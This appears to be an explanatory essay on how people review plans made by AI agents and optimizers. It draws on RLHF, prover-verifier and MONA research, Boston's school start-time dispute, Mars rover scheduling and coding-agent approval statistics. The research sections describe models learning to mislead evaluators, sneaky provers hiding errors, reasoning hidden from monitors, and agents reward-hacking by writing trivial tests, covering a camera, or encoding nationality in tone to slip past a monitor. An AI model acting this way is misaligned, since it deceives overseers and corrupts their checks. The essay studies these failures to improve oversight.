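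The testers worked in a specially prepared environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result while promoting a feature that replaces these approvals with an automated check. The testers reviewed single commands, and people may examine whole plans more closely. Anthropic reports that in real use, people reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to approve a command. But a manager who has approved 50 of an agent's steps without finding a problem is in a similar position to the testers.

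None of the ways of presenting an agent's plan or work reliably increased the share of errors that people found. The specification for Magentic-UI appeared to increase this share, but after the researchers balanced the tasks, it changed only speed and confidence. Waypoint changed what developers asked for and made them more willing to approve, but its effect on how many errors they found is unknown. Letting people edit plans improved one flawed plan a little and made several good ones worse.

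The robot experiment had a better result, perhaps because the more successful explanations gave people figures they could compare with what they already knew. A green check mark or a report of "staffing requirements met" from the clinic's agent gives a head nurse nothing specific to dispute. But if the agent reports "night nurses needed for the extra Tuesday session: 0", the nurse can see that the number is wrong.

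## Experiments in training models to produce checkable output

If an agent reports "night nurses needed for the extra Tuesday session: 0", the head nurse can dispute the number, but language models don't reliably write such lines unprompted. Developers can try to train them to do so. Training adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward, so the reward has to reflect whether people can check the output, not just whether they like it.

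### Rewarding what people approve

Approval is the easiest thing to reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate a language model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to catch errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

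In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. People in a pilot study had checked programs about that thoroughly.

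| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more believable. Faulty programs became more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and some passed every test they wrote. The student evaluators weren't careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones.

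Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in well-run training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the stories. The language model saw only a short opening passage, which was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. For most questions, then, neither model could tell which answer was correct, and training could reward little besides how convincing an answer sounded.

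Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences with the full stories and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two versions or recruit new evaluators, so nothing directly rebuts the human results for programs. But the original training had also cut off about a third of the programming tasks and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

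The missing stories make the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training, but they make it more like the clinic, where the manager rates plans without having seen the nursing contracts. Judging by the rerun, it may help to give raters the missing material, though someone has to know that it is missing.

### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried a different reward at OpenAI. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and replaced the human rater with a small language model, the verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, then scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A much larger language model, the prover, writes the solutions. It is instructed to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or sneaky, by writing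 incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

Write v(x, z) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x. The training aims for two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover writes a correct solution z, and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: if any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution z, then v(x, z) = 0.

No real language model meets either condition perfectly, so the training aims to approximate them. It alternates between two phases. In the first, the verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score correct ones higher. In the second, the prover trains against that verifier. The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether the answer is right, and on V′, which is the solution's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

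| Role | Reward for a correct solution | Reward for an incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky | −V′ | V′ |

A solution that scores no better than average gets a reward of −1 in both the helpful and sneaky roles. An incorrect solution that scores 2 above average gets 2 in the sneaky role and −2 in the helpful role.

The next verifier is also trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. To test this, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds. The provers generally needed more training to fool the later verifiers.

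The surviving errors became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. A sneaky solution from a late round adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25. The remaining steps follow correctly from that quotient, rounding up to four gallons and charging each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75.

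How well the scheme works depends on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for these sizes.

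### What the training costs and whom it helps

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It was the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution they were given. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 12 language models and found that reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to be less useful to weaker models. The most accurate model, at 81%, ranked eleventh for usefulness. The paper didn't test people, who may find different things hard to follow.

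People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately after it was trained with the verifier as before. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. The accuracy a language model loses when it is trained for checkable as well as correct output is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with training for both and 80% with training for correctness alone, a tax of 20 percentage points.

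The legibility tax isn't inherent in the school problems, since a correct answer stays correct when somebody explains it clearly. A better training method might therefore remove it. Making a solver's plan more legible can change the plan itself, as with the clinic's equal plan, which scores lower because its numbers of sessions are different.

Each person saw both correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover, so the results show that people can find honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions, with a minute for each. Their accuracy was fairly high at first and fell in later rounds. This decline fits the idea that errors which fool a small verifier also fool people, but fatigue could also explain it. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues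 warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### One language model solves and another explains

Kirchner and colleagues suggested finding the answer first and writing a readable justification afterwards. Kim and Lee built such a system, training a solver only for correct answers and then keeping it fixed. A second language model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky translator writes justifications for incorrect answers, and receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

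| Language model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with a verifier | 22.3% |

The solver alone and the solver with its translator differ by about one problem in the test, so the tax almost disappears. But the comparison with the single prover exaggerates the improvement, because that prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score.

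To keep the translation faithful, training subtracts a fixed amount from the translator's reward whenever its final answer differs from the solver's. After training, the two agreed 99.8% of the time. When the solver is wrong, a high score from the verifier lowers the translator's reward instead of raising it, which reduces the incentive to make a bad answer persuasive.

This kind of faithfulness applies only to the answer, so the translator can give reasons that the solver never used. That does no harm in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. But it matters for a rota if the solver chose six complex sessions partly because the contracts let the clinic avoid paying overtime. The translator could justify the same rota by its 36 points without mentioning overtime, and the faithfulness penalty would not change.

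Kim and Lee also ran no tests with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but in other research these qualities misled people who were comparing plans for answering trivia questions. The language models were small and old, and the verifier was about a fifth the size of the other models, a much smaller gap than the thousandfold difference at OpenAI. The experiment shows that the accuracy can be recovered, but not that people find more errors in the translations.

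### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Reading the solver's own reasoning instead of a translation is becoming a less dependable option for reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

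One of these properties is a language model's need to write out its working on hard problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The language models tested before it could only solve problems that would take those students up to about 6 minutes.

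A language model that can do this could compare several rotas and choose one without recording why. The clinic's agent might once have written that the contracts show a loss of 4 points per complex session but the manager's rating ignores it. A manager who read that line would have found the hidden loss at once. If the agent writes only the rota, the manager has to work out who will be on the ward each night and compare that with the contracts.

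Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a language model for readable reasoning could lower its accuracy and encourage it to conceal its aims. They prefer to leave the reasoning alone and apply the training to a separate explanation. That explanation can make a plan's consequences easier to check, but it doesn't reveal how the model chose the plan.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

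Another approach changes which plans the agent learns to make. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. It may discover a strategy whose early steps look harmless and pay off later in a way nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove the later rewards. The agent instead maximizes

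r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, a the action, r^I the immediate reward and r^A an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to help. A scheme that the overseer can't follow earns nothing extra, even if it would work.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary training in three settings.

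In a programming task, an agent wrote tests and then a program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The agent trained with MONA wrote better programs but earned less measured reward, although both methods used the same scores for each step. The researchers had told the language model to program badly at the start so that training could improve it.

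In the second setting, an agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with concern, without mentioning nationality in either summary. The agent trained with MONA made fewer correct decisions, about as many as possible without knowing nationality.

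The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole under a camera, which ended the task when it detected a block going in. Under ordinary training, the agent covered the camera with one block and then collected the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the forecasts very inaccurate, the agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task, but over some range of steps it still succeeded without covering the camera.

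Most of the lost reward was therefore reward that nobody wanted the agent to earn. But MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good plans. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. Similarly, MONA would have kept the people in Yudkowsky's example safe from an air conditioner they couldn't understand, but they wouldn't have had the use of it.

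The protection also disappears if the forecast depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the agent finished each case and its result served as the forecast. The agent again learned to pass nationality through the tone of its summaries. A hospital that scored each step of a plan by simulating the outcome could have the same problem, because a scheme that worked in the simulation would earn approval even if nobody understood it.

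MONA also doesn't help with harm done in a single step. If the manager's forecasts underestimate the cost of night nursing, an agent trained on them will still propose too many complex sessions. The method stops an agent from learning to exploit the manager's ignorance over several steps, such as by underestimating night staffing now to make a later rota look good, but it doesn't supply the fact the manager is missing. The experiments used no human overseers, so they don't show how well a manager would forecast. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered low-risk and easy enough to monitor by other means.

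### Known answers and hidden costs

A plausible line in a school mathematics solution can contain an error that a reader can find in a few seconds by recomputing it. A plan can contain the same kind of error, such as a rota that needs 20 clerical hours when the office has 18. Training a language model against a small verifier might well make it lay out such figures where a reviewer can check them.

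The two cases differ in whether the reader has the information needed to check the answer. The painting problem states every area and price, so a careful reader can find the mistake without knowing the flatmates. The clinic's model leaves out the ward, so a verifier that had learned only to follow arithmetic would accept a flawless derivation of 36 points, and a person with 45 seconds to check it probably would too.

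Training a verifier to detect hidden drawbacks would require examples where those drawbacks are known. The clinic could use old plans whose consequences it has since discovered, and reward a sneaky planner for proposals that look good to the verifier but went badly in practice. The verifier might then learn to mark down any plan that doesn't state its night staffing. But the old plans wouldn't directly train it to detect kinds of drawbacks that never appeared in them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned where answers are known will carry over to areas where they aren't, but they trained on a single set of problems and didn't test this.

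The choice of "correct" answers could make the problem worse. If the clinic used its solver's optimal plans as the answer key, two routine and six complex sessions would count as correct, and the better plan of four routine and three complex sessions would count as an error. The helpful prover would then earn its reward by making the clearest and most convincing case it could for the worse plan.

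## Reports and records from organizations that approve machine-made plans

Some organizations have described how they came to approve or reject an optimizer's plan, and a few companies have counted how often people approve the plans of AI agents. Unlike most people in the experiments, the reviewers in these reports know the work and are affected by the result. But each organization presented its plan in only one way, so we can't tell how the same reviewers would have reacted to a different presentation.

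Boston's public schools come closest to offering a comparison. In 2017, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed two plans for the district, one for bus routes and one for school start times. The district adopted the routes but withdrew the start times about two weeks after its school committee had unanimously approved the start-time reform.

### Boston's bus routes

Boston spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transportation, and its staff drew the routes by hand. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the optimizer that took over this work. It assigns students to stops, joins the stops into trips, and combines trips to different schools into a daily schedule for each bus. The best trips for one school can be bad for the whole system, so the optimizer computes several sets of trips per school and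 chooses among them for all schools at once.

The staff's routes needed 650 buses and the optimizer's needed 530. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. Removing all 120 would have saved an estimated $10 to $15 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Two years in, the district was still running around 620 buses, according to the education news site The 74.

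Staff could also repair the routes one at a time. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that by the third year the district ran the optimizer each summer, and staff changed the routes by hand during the school year. Some students need the same driver every year, and others have been in fights and can't share a bus. If the optimizer puts one of these students on the wrong bus, somebody who knows the student can fix it by changing only a route or two.

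### Boston's start times

Start times are harder to repair piece by piece. A bus serves several schools in succession, so moving one school can leave the bus too little time to reach the next. The optimizer picks a time t(S) for every school S so as to minimize

Σ a(S, t(S)) + Σ b(S, t(S), S′, t(S′)).

The first sum runs over schools. Each a is the penalty for giving one school a certain start time, such as the number of its high school students who would start before 8:00. The second sum runs over pairs of schools, and each b measures how badly two schools' start times fit together, for example because the same bus couldn't serve both. The district decides how much weight each objective gets.

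After consulting the public, the district settled on four aims: have more high school students start after 8:00, have fewer elementary students finish after 4:00, favor schools with many special education students, and put the money saved on buses into classrooms. It wanted to do this fairly across the city. Keeping the changes small was not one of the aims. The MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose one of the resulting schedules.

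*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, written by the researchers with district officials, gives the main effects.

| | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students dismissed after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Schools with a new start time | | 85% |
| Median change | | 1 hour |
| Further saving on buses | | $12 million a year |

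On December 6, 2017, the committee approved a policy that start times should optimize the district's stated criteria, according to Bertsimas and colleagues. The committee had thus approved the plan's objective before the families who would live with the plan saw the actual times, which they received the following evening.

By Sunday, a petition against the changes had more than 4,500 signatures. The district paused the plan to gather more comments and then, on December 22, dropped it for the coming year.

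### What the schedule would have cost families

WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported the objections raised in the first days. Seventeen schools, most of them for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. At Mendell Elementary School, dismissal would have moved from 4:10 to 1:55. This would have served the district's aim of fewer dismissals after 4:00, but no more than a move to 3:55 would have, because a count of late dismissals does not measure the hours between dismissal and the end of a parent's working day. One Mendell father, an attorney, expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care and to leave his five-year-old at school for 11 hours.

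A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a price of $325 a month per child for after-school care at one elementary school, or $3,250 over a ten-month school year. At that price, new bills for about 3,700 children would equal the projected $12 million. The district only needed to know whether the number of families who would pay was nearer to 500 or 10,000, much as the clinic's manager only needs to know whether nursing subtracts more than 3 points.

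Other problems depended on facts about one school. The Henderson School teaches children with special medical needs alongside other students, and its start time would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One father told WBUR that his family needs almost two hours to leave the house with his three-year-old, who is fed breakfast overnight through a tube and travels with a nurse. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. Because that aim was already in writing, this problem was easier to catch than the missing cost of after-school care. An official with a list of such schools and their new times could have quickly questioned the Henderson's.

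A parent might also have asked what it would cost to move only the Henderson back to 8:30. The optimizer could have estimated that, because it searches by changing the times of small groups of schools and recomputing the total. WBUR found that the district's website suggested after-school programs, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but not recomputing one school's time.

The dispute over fairness was also about what the district had measured. Its analysis found that the changes did not fall more heavily on any racial or income group. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that about 54% of the students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the existing schedule, that was the most common start time only for white students. But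 the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, opposed the plan, arguing that parents of color more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours and can't pay for extra care. Even if each group gets an equal share of the good start times, some families can face much larger bills for care, and an analysis of start times alone won't show that.

### Why Boston withdrew the plan

Boston may have had a good plan and explained it badly. Joi Ito, who had co-signed a newspaper article criticizing the changes, later met the MIT team and changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood its aims. He adds that nearly everyone in a photograph of the protesters was white, although white families make up only about 15% of the district. Families who stood to gain had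 less reason to protest, so the size of the opposition is a poor measure of whether the new schedule was worse than the old one.

Yet many of the angry parents understood the main aim. They told WBUR that they supported later hours for high schools but couldn't see why their own school's hours had to change so much. A clearer explanation of teenagers' sleep would not have helped them pay for after-school care.

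Others objected to the size and suddenness of the change. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The optimizer could have handled this limit easily, by making a(S, t) very large for any time more than an hour from the school's present one. A second run would have shown how many more buses or early high school starts the limit would require. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the model can include the families' concerns as objectives.

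In the letter withdrawing the plan, the superintendent conceded that the shifts "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, 2017). This supports the view that the model had missed or undervalued something.

It is also possible that no schedule with these benefits would have been acceptable. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) treats the dispute as a conflict between people that computing could not settle. The district's survey gives this view some support. Parents disagreed about the best start time even within a single school, and the MIT team found that raising the overall satisfaction score by one point could require dozens of extra buses. But the survey was an imperfect guide to preferences because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

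Parents named specific burdens that the district's aims did not cover, so their objections suggest that the plan overlooked those burdens and changed too much, not just that it was poorly explained. Better communication could still have brought out the burdens sooner. Goodman notes that the consultation reached about 10,000 people but didn't make clear how individual schedules would change or let families try out the model. The Boston Teachers Union's website also carried a statement objecting to a lack of transparency. Parents who hear only that the district wants healthier hours for teenagers have little to add until they see a specific time, such as 7:15, next to the name of their child's school and can list the consequences.

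### What San Francisco did differently

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, a member of the MIT team, for help with its own start times. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian and with Sébastien Martin, who had also been on the Boston project. Their paper in *Management Science*, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes the result.

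An article from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, describes what the researchers changed between Boston and San Francisco. In Boston, computing a schedule took 30 minutes. For San Francisco, they used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. Instead of looking for the single best schedule, they collected a few thousand that were "good enough", meaning they would not push bus spending far over budget. They then built a spreadsheet where officials could tick the conditions they cared about and see the best schedules that met them.

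This let people who knew the schools choose among near-optimal schedules. The district chose one that let many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time, so that their teachers could attend training. An official would struggle to say how many buses such a benefit is worth, but can easily ask for schedules that have it.

Delarue and his co-authors also offer a general argument for the spreadsheet. When officials need researchers to compute each new option, and researchers need officials to say what is wrong with the last one, each group spends much of its time waiting. In their mathematical model, reducing this dependence helps more than making either group work faster. They conclude that better interactive tools deserve more investment than faster optimizers, although their own tool was practical only because the optimizer had become fast.

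All 133 schools adopted new times in 2021, and the district saves more than $5 million a year on buses. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, says that in a survey, a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes.

*Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses to the survey, reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, only just above neutral.

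| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

The district used only three start times, so parents given their third choice got the time they liked least. Even if the spreadsheet helped officials, it did not make these parents content with that time.

San Francisco also had advantages unrelated to how the plan was presented. The law required some schools to change their times. Classes were online while officials worked on the plan, which Delarue calls a chance to start with a clean slate. The favorable account of the project comes mostly from the researchers and their institutions. The spreadsheet may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from one success and one failure in different cities.

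A later simulation tests part of the idea. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, blame the failure in Boston on people feeling excluded from the process. They used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played parents, principals and other interested people, each with hidden preferences that assigned a value to every schedule. Another language model, with a solver, had to find the schedule its partner valued most.

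It succeeded 65% of the time when the two could converse and 17% of the time when they had only one exchange, even though the simulated person tried to mention everything relevant at the start. Seeing and objecting to proposals evidently brought out preferences that an opening description missed. But the researchers had fixed every preference in advance, so the simulation has no equivalent of a drawback that nobody knew about until the list of times came out.

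### Why an activity is missing from a Mars rover's day

The operators of NASA's Perseverance rover review a new schedule for almost every Martian day. Scientists submit activities, such as taking a picture or using the robot arm, and a scheduler called Copilot tries to fit them in. It takes the activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. A more thorough search would take too long on the rover's slow computer, and the team wanted to use the same method on the ground and on board.

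When an activity doesn't fit in the Mars 2020 rover's schedule, the scheduling software, Copilot, leaves it out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) presents Crosscheck, a tool that shows operators the schedule and finds why an activity was left out.

Crosscheck begins by finding the point at which the missing activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the more important half of the activities that came before. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle is in the other half; otherwise, it is in the half that was rerun. Crosscheck keeps halving the list this way, so it needs only about six reruns for 64 earlier activities.

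Crosscheck then works out when each condition on the activity holds. Suppose a rock measurement must start between 12:00 and 14:00, needs the robot arm, and can begin only after a drive that ends at 15:00. The arm is free all afternoon. Each condition can be met on its own, but no start time satisfies both the time window and the drive requirement. Crosscheck tests single conditions first, then pairs, then groups of three, and reports the smallest groups that leave no time for the activity. An operator can then widen the window or schedule the drive earlier.

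If the conditions leave some time, the obstacle may be energy or heat. The rover's battery charges only while the rover sleeps, and an instrument needs longer heating in colder air. Crosscheck can report that the battery would run too low at the only available time, or that a heater isn't allowed to operate then.

These explanations cover only what Copilot did, not whether another schedule could work. If an earlier activity took the arm at 13:00 but could have used it just as well at 10:00, a different order might fit both activities. Crosscheck shows the conflict, but the operator has to think of moving the earlier activity.

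The scientists have a great advantage over the clinic's manager because they notice immediately when an activity they asked for is missing. Agrawal and colleagues think that users can also generally infer a forgotten constraint from the schedule when its absence leads Copilot to put an activity at an unsuitable time. A reviewer would need that ability to find a plan's hidden drawbacks. The claim is plausible for specialists who look at one day's activities on a machine they know well, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. The developers built Crosscheck for the harder question of why something didn't happen.

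*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 the team was using Copilot, part of the same system as Crosscheck, every day to schedule the rover's sleep and heating. A scheduler that would run on the rover was still in development. Activities on the earlier Curiosity rover had finished an average of 28% sooner than predicted, and an onboard scheduler could use the spare time.

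The onboard scheduler would also change what the operators approve. They would send the rover a list of activities and conditions without fixed times, and the rover would set the times during the day. No one on Earth would see the final schedule before the rover carried it out, but operators can use Copilot to simulate the scheduler and examine likely schedules in advance.

### A readable rule in Google's data centers

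Google's data centers run a function that an AI agent wrote. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, in which language models write and revise programs and an automatic test selects those that score best. One of its tasks was to improve how Google assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine with twenty idle processors and no free memory can't accept another job, so those processors go to waste. The agent's short function compares a job's needs with a machine's free processors and memory and scores how well they match.

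The researchers tested the function in a simulator based on past workloads before Google used it. The company reports that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which is a large amount at its size.

The researchers also had a neural network trained for the same task. They chose the function partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. But the function also performed better than the network, so Google didn't have to give up any capacity to use it. The choice shows that a company may value readable code, but not how much capacity it would give up for it.

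A short function makes some omissions easy to see. An engineer who reads it knows that it considers only processors and memory. If placing a job also affects something else, such as network traffic, the engineer can check whether another part of the system handles it. The published report gives no count of the faults engineers found by reading the code. Most of the evidence that the function worked came from the simulator and later measurements.

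### How often people approve an agent's plans

Usage records cover far more decisions than any of these cases. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

That guess is reasonable, but neither figure measures how well people review. Suppose 39 of an agent's 100 plans are flawed. Users who reject exactly those 39 review perfectly, while users who reject 39 at random stop about 15 flawed plans, approve the other 24, and reject about 24 good ones. The rejection rate is 39% either way. Likewise, approving 97% of commands is right if 97% of them are harmless. People may also reject a plan without finding an error, because they have changed their minds or want to add something.

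The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that nobody had to approve. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. People therefore let through a larger share of commands unread than the approval rate suggests.

Anthropic looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4% where an automated check had replaced the user's approval. These figures are more informative than an approval rate because they reflect what happened afterwards. The comparison is weak, though, because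 users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for risky work. Also, a language model graded the harm, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, has an agent called HULA that reads a description of a programming task and proposes which files to change and how. An engineer can edit the plan before approving it, and HULA then writes the code. Atlassian's paper *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) follows 527 of these plans through to their final outcomes.

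| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| HULA proposed a plan | 527 | |
| An engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| An engineer submitted the code for review | 95 | 25% |
| The team accepted the code | 56 | 59% |

Only about one in eight approved plans led to code that the team accepted. Some of the other plans may have been sound, because HULA could have written bad code from a good plan or the engineer could have found it quicker to do the work by hand. But the 82% approval rate alone would give far too favorable an idea of how the work turned out. It also can't be compared directly with Claude Code's figures, because HULA's engineers could repair a plan before approving it.

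*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that reviewers approve more agent-written code as they gain experience, with the approval rate rising from 27.9% to 42.4%. The title suggests that reviewers become less careful as agents' work grows familiar, but the rise could also mean that they learn which unusual-looking code is harmless or give the agents more suitable tasks. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are accepting good code they used to reject needlessly or letting through more faulty code.

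To tell these apart, an organization needs to know which plans were flawed. It could ask an independent expert to examine a random sample of approved and rejected plans, or plant known flaws, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 paid testers. Even then, the expert would have to know what the work involves. A record of approvals would show Boston's start-time reform as unanimously approved, and an expert who judged the schedule only by the district's four aims would have agreed.
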